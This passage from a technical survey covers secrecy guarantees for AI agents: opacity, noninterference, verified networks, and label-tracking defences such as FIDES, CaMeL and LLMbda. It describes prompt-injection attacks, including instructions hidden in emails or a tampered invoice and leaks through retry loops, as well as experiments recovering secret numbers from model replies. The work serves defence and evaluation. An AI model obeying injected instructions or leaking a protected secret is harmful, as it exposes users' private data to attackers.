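Each entry in the matrix for signal o is the probability that the system, when in state j, emits o and then moves to state i. The program multiplies the starting probabilities by the matrix for each signal in turn. This gives the probability of the whole sequence and of each state the system could have reached, and hence the probability of the secret. Since θ enters only through π_θ, the program can differentiate the whole calculation.

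To respect the floor, the program gives the reward a weight λ and works with

> L(θ, λ) = H(Z | Y) + λ(V(θ) − ζ)

In each round, the algorithm changes θ to increase L. It also raises λ if the reward is below the floor and lowers λ if the reward is above it. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process settles on a policy that meets the floor and that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

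### What the trained agents achieved

The main test was a small grid world where a robot had 12 steps to reach a goal. Five sensors covered parts of the grid, and each missed the robot 30% of the time. Six possible signals over 12 steps give more than two billion sequences, so the program estimated the entropy from a sample. Another test used a graph with seven states, two actions and five steps.

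| Environment | Secret | Uncertainty left, in bits (maximum) | Reward (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whether the robot ends in a secret cell | 0.888 (1) | 0.313 (0.3) |
| Grid | Which of three cells it started in | 1.01 (1.58) | 0.311 (0.3) |
| Graph | How much of a task the agent has completed | 1.115 (1.585) | 0.207 (0.2) |

In the first test, the robot learned to wander in and out of sensor ranges, which confused the observer but reduced the robot's time at the goal. By Fano's inequality, 0.888 bits of remaining uncertainty means that even the best guess would be wrong at least 30% of the time. On the graph, the observer's best guess was wrong 38% of the time, compared with about 20% against a standard method that rewards random behaviour without considering what the observer can see.

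Each of these policies was a table with one adjustable number for every combination of state and action, not a neural network. The method could also train a network whose probabilities change smoothly with θ, but each matrix would still need a row and a column for every state. For a single 16-slot calendar with 43 million states, that is nearly two quadrillion entries per matrix. The program also requires the environment's probabilities in advance.

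### An agent that remembers

The policies in these tests choose an action from the current state alone. Shi and colleagues prove with a small example that memory can help. An agent has two steps and can wait or move at each. If it moves, it lands with equal probability in a secret state with a red sensor or a harmless state with a blue sensor, and stays there. At every step, each sensor has a one-half chance of detecting an agent in its state.

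Without memory, the agent has to use the same probability of moving both times, because its state doesn't change until it moves. By their formula, the best such policy leaves the observer with about 0.41 bits of uncertainty. An agent with memory can wait once and then move, which leaves 0.5 bits. The sensors then have only one chance to detect it, and if neither does, the observer considers both states equally likely. To train policies with memory, a designer can add the memory's contents to the state, which makes the model larger.

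The example also shows a weakness of entropy as an objective, since the policy that scores better reveals the secret slightly more often. The agent that waits and then moves ends up in the secret state and sets off the red sensor, making the observer certain of the secret, in 25% of runs, compared with about 23% under the best policy without memory. An agent that always waited would never reveal the secret, but it would score zero because the observer would be certain that it wasn't in the secret state. Training can therefore push an agent into secret states just to keep the observer uncertain. This is another reason to limit the probability of the secret after each reply when the constraint is one-sided.

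### Turning a formula into a reward

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) derives the reward from a formula in HyperLTL, a logic for comparing several executions. The method learns from trial runs, so the environment's probabilities don't need to be known.

The HyperLTL formula for opacity combines "for all" with "there exists". To train on such a formula, Hsu and colleagues replace "there exists" with a function that takes the first execution and produces the second, a step called Skolemization. The function can then be learned, like a policy.

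The program then computes how close the executions come to satisfying the formula and uses that number as a reward, since "true" and "false" give a learner little guidance. "The agents are less than 3 cells apart" becomes 3 minus their distance. The program takes the smaller of two numbers for "and" and the larger for "or". It takes the smallest number over time for "always" and the largest for "eventually". An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to train a neural network that supplies one policy for each execution in the formula.

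None of the tests involved a secret. In one, a firefighter had to put out three fires while a medic reached two victims. The two had to stay within two cells of each other, and the medic couldn't enter a burning cell until the firefighter had put out the fire. On a three-by-three grid, the medic took 144 steps on average to reach both victims, compared with 787 when training used a hand-written reward. On a five-by-five grid, the medic took about 8,000 steps, while training with the hand-written reward produced no policy that could reach both victims within 10,000. Other tests included a treasure hunt and the domino puzzle used in Achilleos's undecidability proof, with five or six dominoes.

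To use the method for opacity, the designer would have to make both executions come from the same policy. The method gives each execution its own policy, so the harmless execution may come from a policy that nobody deploys. Suppose the first policy is policy B, and the second answers "busy" about a work meeting. The two executions look the same, so the reward is high, but the deployed assistant still reveals every medical appointment.

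Neither training method guarantees that the resulting policy keeps the secret. The convergence theorem of Shi and colleagues doesn't limit how much the policy leaks. Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal network maximizes the probability that the formula holds, but training may not find that network, and the maximum probability may be less than 1. In a test where two robots had to avoid each other, robots trained with HypRL averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions on two of the four maps. With a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, there were no collisions on any map, but the robots needed 75 steps instead of 12 on the map where HypRL averaged 0.53 collisions.

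### Joining two copies of a network

To prove that a network obeys a rule, a verifier can translate the network into equations. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the common ReLU design, it passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A solver can then search for inputs that break the rule. If it establishes that none exist, the rule holds for every possible input.

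Noninterference compares two executions, so in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) apply self-composition to a network, writing out the network's equations twice with separate variables for each copy. One of their rules, a form of fairness, requires the network to put two people in the same class if they differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. If the attribute is the secret and the class is what the observer sees, this rule is noninterference for a single decision.

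They add an exception for cases where the network isn't confident. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and close to that boundary a tiny change in the input can flip the class. Their rule therefore applies only if the network gives its answer to one of the two inputs a probability above a threshold κ:

> ∀x ∀x′. (x and x′ are comparable, and the confidence for x is above κ) → same class

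They tested four networks of up to 50 neurons each, so a joined pair had up to 100 neurons. One network predicted credit risk, and another predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

| Network | Attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Gender | 0.5 | proof | 10 seconds |
| Credit risk | Age | 0.5 | proof | 11 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
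| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proof | 2 hours 51 minutes |

The counterexample is less exact than the table suggests, because the solver works only with straight-line functions and must approximate confidence. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the method can't decide for thresholds in between.

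The approximation gets worse as the number of possible answers grows. For n answers, the error can reach about

> (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The possible error is zero for two answers, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five, which is the largest number of answers the method can handle. A language model that chooses its next word from 100,000 candidates would have a possible error of 0.99, which makes any threshold meaningless.

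The exception weakens a secrecy guarantee because the secret can still change the network's answer whenever confidence is low. An assistant that picks one of a few fixed replies could do without the exception, since "medical" and "work" are separate categories and no boundary divides near-identical cases. The solver would then only have to check that the same reply scores highest in both copies, without approximating confidence.

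### Agents that act over many steps

A conversation involves a series of decisions. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies systems in which one or more neural agents act repeatedly and remember what they have seen. At each step, an agent's network takes the current observation and a hidden state, which serves as its memory, and produces an action and a new hidden state. The environment may respond in any of several ways, and a proof has to cover them all.

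Their verifier first computes lower and upper bounds for every quantity, step by step. This is fast, but the bounds may be too loose to settle the question. If they are, the verifier solves exact equations for all the steps together. The bounds still help here. For example, a neuron whose input is certain to be positive needs no case distinction.

An algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for a fixed number of steps. Over unlimited time the problem is undecidable in general, but the verifier can sometimes prove that a property holds forever. It does this by finding a set of situations that includes every starting situation and that the system never leaves, and checking that the property holds throughout the set.

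In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the verifier proved within 12 seconds, at each of four angle limits, that the pole would stay balanced forever. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, the verifier took more than two hours at one limit and exceeded the 10,000-second cut-off at two others. In another test, an agent with two layers of 32 units landed a spacecraft in wind. Checking the spacecraft's angle after ten steps took 7 to 9 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for a method from 2023. With two or four agents moving around together, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

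Even these proofs concern a simplified world. The motion of a pole involves trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with straight-line approximations.

Neither verifier checks K or opacity. Athavale and colleagues compare pairs of inputs but only for a single decision, and Hosseini and colleagues follow agents over time but check one execution at a time. A developer could probably test noninterference in a conversation by combining the two ideas and following two copies of the same agent at once.

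### Naming the harmless explanation in advance

Two copies of the network aren't enough to verify opacity, because a medical calendar violates it only if no harmless calendar gets the same reply. Each medical calendar would therefore require a second search through the harmless ones, but these solvers look for a single set of values that breaks a rule.

The designer can avoid the second search by specifying the match. Let g be a function that takes a calendar and replaces the medical appointment with a work meeting. The solver then checks

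> ∀x. medical(x) → see(x) = see(g(x))

This formula contains only "for all", so two copies are enough. If it holds, every medical calendar has a harmless counterpart that looks the same, so the appointment is opaque. This is Skolemization again, but the designer writes the function instead of training it.

Policy A passes this check. The assistant that says "I'll get back to you" about medical and free slots is also opaque, but it fails. It would pass if g made the slot free instead, so a policy can fail just because the designer chose the wrong match. In a conversation, the same harmless calendar has to be consistent with every reply, since an observer who remembers the earlier replies could otherwise rule it out.

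### From small networks to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program usually draws one at random. The softmax formula that produces these probabilities never gives exactly zero. If the program draws from the full list, any reply can therefore follow from any calendar, so every run with a medical appointment has a matching run without one that gives the same reply. The appointment is then opaque even if the assistant almost always answers "at the doctor's".

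Noninterference has the opposite defect, that nearly every model violates it, because changing a word in the calendar almost always shifts the probabilities a little. Both properties become informative again if the program always picks the most likely token. For a model that samples tokens at random, a useful constraint has to limit how much a reply can raise the probability of the secret.

Another obstacle is that an assistant's environment includes the people who write to it. Shi and colleagues need the environment's exact probabilities, and Hosseini and colleagues need equations that cover everything it might do, but nobody has equations for what a colleague will ask next. HypRL doesn't need the probabilities, but it does need an environment to train in, and a simulated colleague may never ask the question that exposes the secret.

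Deciding when two pieces of text look the same to an observer is also hard. If the observation map returns the exact text, "He's busy then" and "He is busy then" count as different, although the difference may mean nothing. If the map records only whether the assistant offered to move the meeting, it misses that the assistant is unusually apologetic whenever the slot is medical. The ideal map would group texts from which the observer would draw the same conclusions, but the check is supposed to find out what those conclusions are. Using the exact text is safer, provided the check compares the probabilities of replies instead of requiring the replies to be identical.

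The number of possible situations is also an obstacle. A context of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different values. Most are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ would remain. The standard opacity check works with sets of states, so if every context is a state, it could have to handle 2 to the power 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sets.

A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out network verifiers, because they don't check inputs one by one. The networks that Athavale and colleagues checked accept infinitely many inputs. The size and design of the network matter more. Each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases, and a language model has far more neurons than the 50 or so in these tests. Language models also use softmax inside their layers as well as at the output, so errors from approximating softmax could accumulate.

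### Scoring replies and sampling conversations

A developer who can't prove a constraint can still measure how well a model meets it. Language models have an advantage here, because a developer with access to the model can compute the probability of any given reply. She takes a reply y that the assistant wrote, runs the model on each of the three possible calendars and reads off how likely y was in each case. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an informed colleague would assign to the secret:

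> P(medical | y) = 0.1 · P(y | medical) / (0.1 · P(y | medical) + 0.5 · P(y | work) + 0.4 · P(y | free))

Suppose the reply "He's tied up then" has a probability of 0.02 if the slot is medical, 0.004 if it holds a work meeting and practically zero if it is free. The reply then raises the probability of a medical appointment from 0.1 to 0.5. The developer can calculate this without waiting for the phrase to come up again, as she would have to if she could only count replies. Averaging over many sampled replies also gives an estimate of the conditional entropy, much as Shi and colleagues estimate it from sampled signals.

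This works best if the secret has few possible values and the rest of the context is fixed. If the colleague is also unsure about other entries in the calendar, the developer has to average over those too. Models that reason privately before they answer are harder still, because the probability of a reply is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and the developer can sample only some of them.

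Sampling can support a statistical guarantee. Suppose a leak is a reply that pushes the probability of the secret above the limit. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains one. An assistant with a leak rate just under that bound would still leak almost 1,000 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. In general, N randomly chosen conversations without a leak give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the leak rate, so lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million conversations.

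The guarantee also covers only conversations like those in the sample. A colleague who wants to know about the appointment won't choose her questions at random. If one unusual phrase makes the assistant reveal everything, random testing will almost certainly miss it. When the observer may be hostile, a developer therefore needs to search for bad cases as well as sample ordinary ones, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof.

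### Learning or building a smaller model

Data-driven checking uses recorded runs in place of a complete model. For opacity, a log is good evidence that a medical run has a match if it contains a harmless run that looks the same. If the log contains no match, there may still be one. The log also can't show for certain whether medical runs it doesn't include have matches.

To draw conclusions about unrecorded runs, a developer has to assume something about how the system behaves between the recorded ones. For a physical machine, the developer can often reasonably assume that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionally small change in the output, so each test also covers nearby inputs. Even then, testing every combination of ten values for each of ten inputs takes ten billion tests. For text, the assumption is doubtful, since adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the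 reply.

Another option is abstraction, which replaces a large system with a small one that behaves similarly enough for the check. Shi and colleagues mention earlier work by Yin, Zamani and Liu that extends opacity to systems with continuous states by building finite models. Engineers often build a finite model that includes everything the real system does and perhaps more. This is safe for noninterference, because extra behaviour can only cause false alarms, but not for opacity, because an extra run may provide a harmless explanation that the real system never produces. The model then has to be accurate in both directions, and nobody knows how to establish that for a language model.

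A developer can avoid this problem by restricting the agent until the small model is exact. For example, a component that can't see the calendar could sort each request into one of 20 kinds. The language model would receive only the kind of request and the type of slot, and would choose one of a few fixed replies without any randomness or memory of earlier requests. With three types of slot, there are 60 cases. The developer can run the model on all of them and record the replies in a table. This table describes the policy completely, so the standard algorithms can fully check the policy for opacity.

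## Information-flow control around a language model

Limiting a model to 60 cases makes its policy easy to check but removes most of the reason for using a language model. Information-flow control lets the model write anything, without anyone having to predict what it will write. A program outside the model tracks where the data came from and who may see it, and uses this record to decide whether each message may go out. The program treats the model as a black box that might copy any part of its input into its output.

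### Labels on everything the model reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called FIDES. In its agent loop, the model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool, such as a function that reads the calendar or sends an email. A program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

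Every piece of data has a label with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether its source is trusted. If an output depends on n inputs with reader lists R₁ to Rₙ, then

> readers(output) = R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

and the output is trusted only if every input is. The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context. This is often too strict, since a reply may have nothing to do with most of the context. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating the flows inside a model as an open research problem, because language models mix all their inputs.

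Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against two rules. Data may go only to people on its reader list. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to the call is trusted.

The rule about actions protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Attackers often use such instructions to get private data. If the model follows them, the rule about readers still limits where the data can go.

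### One appointment in an agent loop

Suppose the colleague emails to ask about Thursday at ten, and the user tells the assistant to answer. The slot holds a medical appointment that only the user and the clinic may read about.

If the model reads the calendar entry directly, its whole context becomes off-limits to the colleague. The program then blocks every email the model writes to her, even one that only thanks her for her message. FIDES avoids this by storing the entry in a variable. The model receives the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. It can also have the contents processed by a quarantined model, which is a separate model call with no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into another variable, so it can't add anything to the main conversation.

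| Step | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to answer the email. | anyone |
| The email tool returns the email, which goes into a variable. | user, colleague |
| The calendar tool returns the entry, which goes into another variable. | user, clinic |
| The quarantined model drafts a reply from the email and the entry. | user |
| The assistant tries to send the draft to the colleague. | (blocked) |
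| The quarantined model answers "Is the slot taken?" with yes or no, using only the entry. | user, clinic |
| The assistant sends this answer under an exception for yes-or-no answers. | user, clinic, colleague |

The program blocks the draft regardless of its text, so it would also block one that said only "busy". The assistant can answer the colleague only through an exception, which is a form of declassification. FIDES can base exceptions on the type of a value. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a developer may choose to release it while still blocking free text.

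This doesn't help much if the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question. "Is the appointment medical?" produces an answer with the same label and type as "Is the slot taken?" The exception limits how much information gets out, but not which information. A calendar tool that can report only whether a slot is taken, with a label that lets colleagues read the result, would be safer because a programmer chooses the question once and the model can't change it.

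### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, let g(d) be the result of carrying it out on stored data d. If d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must look the same to an observer who may not read those secrets. The agent therefore can't copy a secret to that observer.

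Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the choice of which tools to call or in what order, so an observer who sees the calls may learn something from them. Policy B satisfies explicit secrecy because each of its replies is a fixed text and only the choice between them depends on the calendar. FIDES would still block a reply that the model wrote after reading the calendar entry, because the text would have the entry's label. Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference, because noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after one that might read a secret.

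CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call. A quarantined model reads outside content and returns values to the program. Injected instructions can therefore change a value but not the program.

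CaMeL also tracks some of the flows that explicit secrecy does not cover. If the program sends an email only when a secret condition holds, the interpreter treats the email as secret. However, CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps. First, the interpreter misses assignments in a branch that the program doesn't take, a long-known problem with monitors that follow a single execution. Second, the interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether a check stopped a run can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit, and many retries can leak more.

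CaMeL uses a subset of Python, which makes such gaps harder to rule out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions and dynamic typing prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a small language designed for security instead.

### A theorem about every agent program

Garby and colleagues designed such a language, called LLMbda. A program can send a message to a model, receive the reply and run it as code. It can also clear the conversation or make a temporary copy of it. A programmer can combine these operations to build a quarantined model call and decide where to use it.

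Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The interpreter runs any code in a reply under the conversation's label, and nothing the code computes can have a less restrictive label. The interpreter also stops any run that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. This closes the gap CaMeL leaves when a branch is not taken.

The guarantee is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI). When two starting situations differ only in data that the observer may not see, TIPNI allows the probabilities of what she sees to differ only by as much as unfinished runs could account for. A run is unfinished if it continues forever or a check stops it.

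Let C₀ and C₁ be two conversations and e₀ and e₁ two programs, and let ∼ₘ mean "looks the same to an observer with clearance m". Let ⟦C, e⟧ₘ give the probability of each result as she would see it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that the run doesn't finish. Two such distributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some distribution ω with a total of at most 1 is at least as large as both for every result. Leaving out the program-counter label, which is the same on both sides, the property is

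> TIPNI(m): if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

For example, suppose an assistant words its replies at random:

| Slot | "busy" | "taken" | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Here ω must give "busy" at least 0.7 and "taken" at least 0.3. These add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If every run finished and the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 for a medical slot but 0.6 and 0.4 for a work meeting, ω would need a total of 1.1, and the assistant would violate TIPNI. For programs that always finish, the two distributions must therefore be equal.

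Garby and colleagues also prove that the leak, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, is at most the average probability of an unfinished run. In the table, both values are 0.1.

The limit gives little protection when a check often stops runs. Suppose the assistant always answers "busy" when the slot holds a work meeting, but a check always stops it when the slot holds a medical appointment. This satisfies TIPNI, with ω assigning "busy" a probability of 1, even though the missing reply reveals the medical appointment.

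The proof constructs ω by running the program but replacing each computation with an empty placeholder as soon as that computation gets a label the observer may not see. The results can't depend on the secret, because this run never uses it. Every result the observer can see is at least as likely as in the real run, since a skipped computation can't get stuck.

Garby and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Lean for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and they proved that its results have the probabilities the theory assigns, assuming that each reply is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. This assumption doesn't limit how badly the model behaves, but it would be false for a model service that remembered earlier conversations.

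### What endorsement may relax

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. In one example from Garby and colleagues, an agent has a quarantined model sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category comes from an untrusted email, so the email tool would reject it. The program can endorse the category, which means marking it as trusted. If i is the integrity part of the label and s the confidentiality part, endorsement changes only i:

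> (i, s) → (i′, s)

A second theorem, insulated TIPNI, shows that endorsing untrusted inputs can't expose secrets. The confidentiality guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes in those inputs and however the program endorses them.

The same theorem can cover declassification with the two parts of the label swapped, but it then protects integrity and no longer limits which secrets get out. That is a problem for a scheduling assistant, which has to reveal whether a slot is free.

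The designer can avoid declassification by splitting the record at the source and labeling "taken" as public and the reason as secret. TIPNI then compares calendars with the same slots taken. It guarantees that, except in unfinished runs, the assistant's replies don't depend on the reason. This is noninterference with "free or not" released.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the banking part of AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Randori first writes a program for the task and tries it out on artificial data, so the error messages it learns from contain nothing untrusted. It then runs the finished program on the real data.

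The test combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times on each of three models. The attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Label checks can block this attack only by forbidding the agent to act on the file, which would also block the genuine task.

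| Agent | Completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks always on | 75% | 65% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 38% |

Randori therefore did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, and turning them on roughly halved CaMeL's score. With only 16 different tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points or more, so the test couldn't have detected a small difference. Without endorsement, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%.

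The security result is less impressive than it looks, partly because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the agent's program would never use. That leaves 423 runs in which the attack had a realistic chance. Even with CaMeL's checks off, attacks succeeded in only five of the 622 runs that finished, so most of the protection in this benchmark comes from writing the program before reading any outside data. The benchmark also scores only whether the attacker's goal succeeded, not what somebody could infer from an ordinary reply.

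### Agents with memory and agents with types

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, but many assistants keep what they have learned. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the attack has no effect until Tuesday. The SPA system stores each result with its label. When planning a later task, the model sees only a description of the result, such as its format and purpose. If the plan uses the result, the result keeps its original label.

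SPA also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan is written in a small language with six kinds of step, and the checker follows the labels through both branches of every condition, including the one the agent doesn't take. For a single request, this probably also prevents the leak through stopped runs, because the checker accepts or rejects the plan before the plan reads any data.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system in which the model writes programs in an existing language, Haskell, instead of a new one. Haskell's types can restrict what a program may do as well as what data it handles, and ELBA runs a program only if it passes the type checker. ELBA tracks information with LIO, an established Haskell library that keeps a current label and raises it whenever the program reads something more restricted.

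An ELBA agent can hand a task to a second agent and receive a result that it can pass on but not read. The second agent works like a quarantined model, except that it may use tools, subject to the same checks. Zhou and colleagues prove that the type system's guarantees for ordinary programs also hold for programs that call agents. These guarantees extend to the code around the agent, including the retry logic, if it is written in the same language, whereas CaMeL does not track that code.

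To test the worst case, Zhou and colleagues forced the agents that read outside data to obey any instructions they found there. They did this in 735 attacked runs for each of four models. No attack succeeded with the checks on, while up to 42% succeeded with them off, depending on the model.

### Comparing an agent with one that can't be hijacked

Noninterference rules out an assistant that tells people when its user is free, and declassification requires someone to write down what each task may release. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses the task as the standard, comparing the actual agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside instructions.

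A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same things, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees something different. The agent is relatively secure if the following holds:

> If the attacker can tell two secrets apart by watching the agent, the attacker could also tell them apart by giving some input to the reference agent.

In one example, an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the assistant is relatively secure. The assistant is not relatively secure if the injected instruction also makes it send a password reset code, which a genuine request wouldn't reveal.

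Dongol proves in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that a simple defence works for every plan. As soon as the agent reads something untrusted, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. If the monitor waits until after the agent has read a secret, an injected call can be made before the tools are removed.

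Relative security can accept an agent that reveals more at once than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker guess a secret and replies whether the guess is right. The attacker can distinguish any two secrets by guessing one of them, so an agent that reveals the whole secret at once is still relatively secure. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version for cases where the amount revealed matters.

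Any leak that is part of the plan also passes the comparison. If an assistant's plan follows policy B, both the assistant and its reference agent reveal the medical appointment without any injection. Relative security can show that an attacker gains nothing by planting instructions, but a designer still has to check the plan against the knowledge constraint.

### What the checks cost

A context's label can only become more restrictive as the model reads more, so an agent that reads everything directly soon can't do much. Hiding data in variables solves only part of this problem. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when there were no attacks.

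| System | Tasks | Model | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without variables | Banking | GPT-4o | 99% | 38% |
| Basic agent without variables | Slack | GPT-4o | 93% | 20% |
| FIDES | Banking | GPT-4o | 65% | 53% |
| FIDES | Slack | GPT-4o | 64% | 48% |
| SPA | All four parts | GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% |
| ELBA | Slack | GPT-5.4 | 76% | 48% |
| CaMeL | Slack | GPT-5.4 | 81% | 24% |

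The systems enforce different rules, so the change within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. FIDES loses less than the basic agent when the checks are turned on, but it starts lower because GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, and FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1.

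Most of SPA's loss comes from plans that use outside data in an action that requires trusted data. Many legitimate tasks do this, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. A better model can't complete these tasks unless somebody relaxes the rules. The loss may be smaller when the rules protect only confidentiality, since these benchmarks mainly test protection against untrusted data.

Somebody also has to assign the labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real developer wouldn't know which fields attacks will use. Girrens and Wang point out that wrong labels or rules can block safe tasks or let unsafe ones through. Some labels are easy to derive, such as the list of people who may read an email, which can be its sender and recipients. Others are easy to get wrong, such as the label of a calendar that the user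 controls but that accepts invitations from strangers.

Exceptions require judgement too, which designers have tried leaving to people and to models. The system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them and ask the user for help less often. For private data, the user approves individual tool calls instead of permanently lowering a label, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve requests they don't understand.

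What the user approves also matters. In an example from Dongol, the user's approval of a reply lets the agent send one message. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send something else. If the user approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a model to judge whether an output reveals a protected record. FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When it needs that judgement, it gives a separate model the record and the proposed output but not the conversation, so the person asking for information can't persuade that model to make an exception. In the paper's tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the other defences. These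 figures are not a guarantee, because they depend on how well the separate model recognises indirect disclosures.

### What a cleared recipient can still infer

Labels track data rather than the facts that a knowledge constraint concerns. In the website example, the list of visited sites and the hash function are each labeled as readable by Bob, so checking one message at a time lets both through. Costa and colleagues note that a program could also check the conversation history, but someone would still have to foresee the combination.

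If hotels may read the user's dietary needs, *InferPriv*'s example request for a low-sugar breakfast passes every check, even though it hints that the user has diabetes. The wording of a permitted message can also reveal more than its author intended.

Information can also leak outside the tracked program. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network messages from their guarantee. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program, which isn't true of a real mailbox or website. Displaying a reply to the user can also leak data if the reply loads an image from someone else's server. Once an email is sent, the label no longer controls what the recipient does with it.

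Even a perfect proof about the assistant doesn't cover what the colleague learns elsewhere. If she can open the team's shared calendar, she may still work out why the slot is taken.

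## What language models reveal while keeping a secret

Many assistants run without label checks and rely on an instruction in the prompt to keep a secret. A developer can test that instruction by changing the secret, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether a reader of the replies can tell the difference. The guesser in *InferPriv* used general knowledge, such as the link between a low-sugar breakfast and diabetes. Other experiments from 2026 found traces of secrets in replies that had nothing to do with them.

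### Recovering a number from unrelated replies

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) set up such a test as a predicate-inference game between a challenger and an adversary, who acts as the observer. A predicate φ is a yes-or-no property of the text in the model's context, such as "the user is pregnant".

1. The challenger draws a context c at random and gives it to the model.
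2. The adversary sends the model k requests from a permitted set and reads the replies.
3. The adversary guesses whether φ is true of c.

Her accuracy is the probability that she guesses right. To cover numbers, the team let her guess each digit separately from ten options.

The team gave eight commercial models a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it. No model disclosed it in 160 direct requests. The team then made ordinary requests, many of them for random numbers, and trained small language models to work out the secret from the replies.

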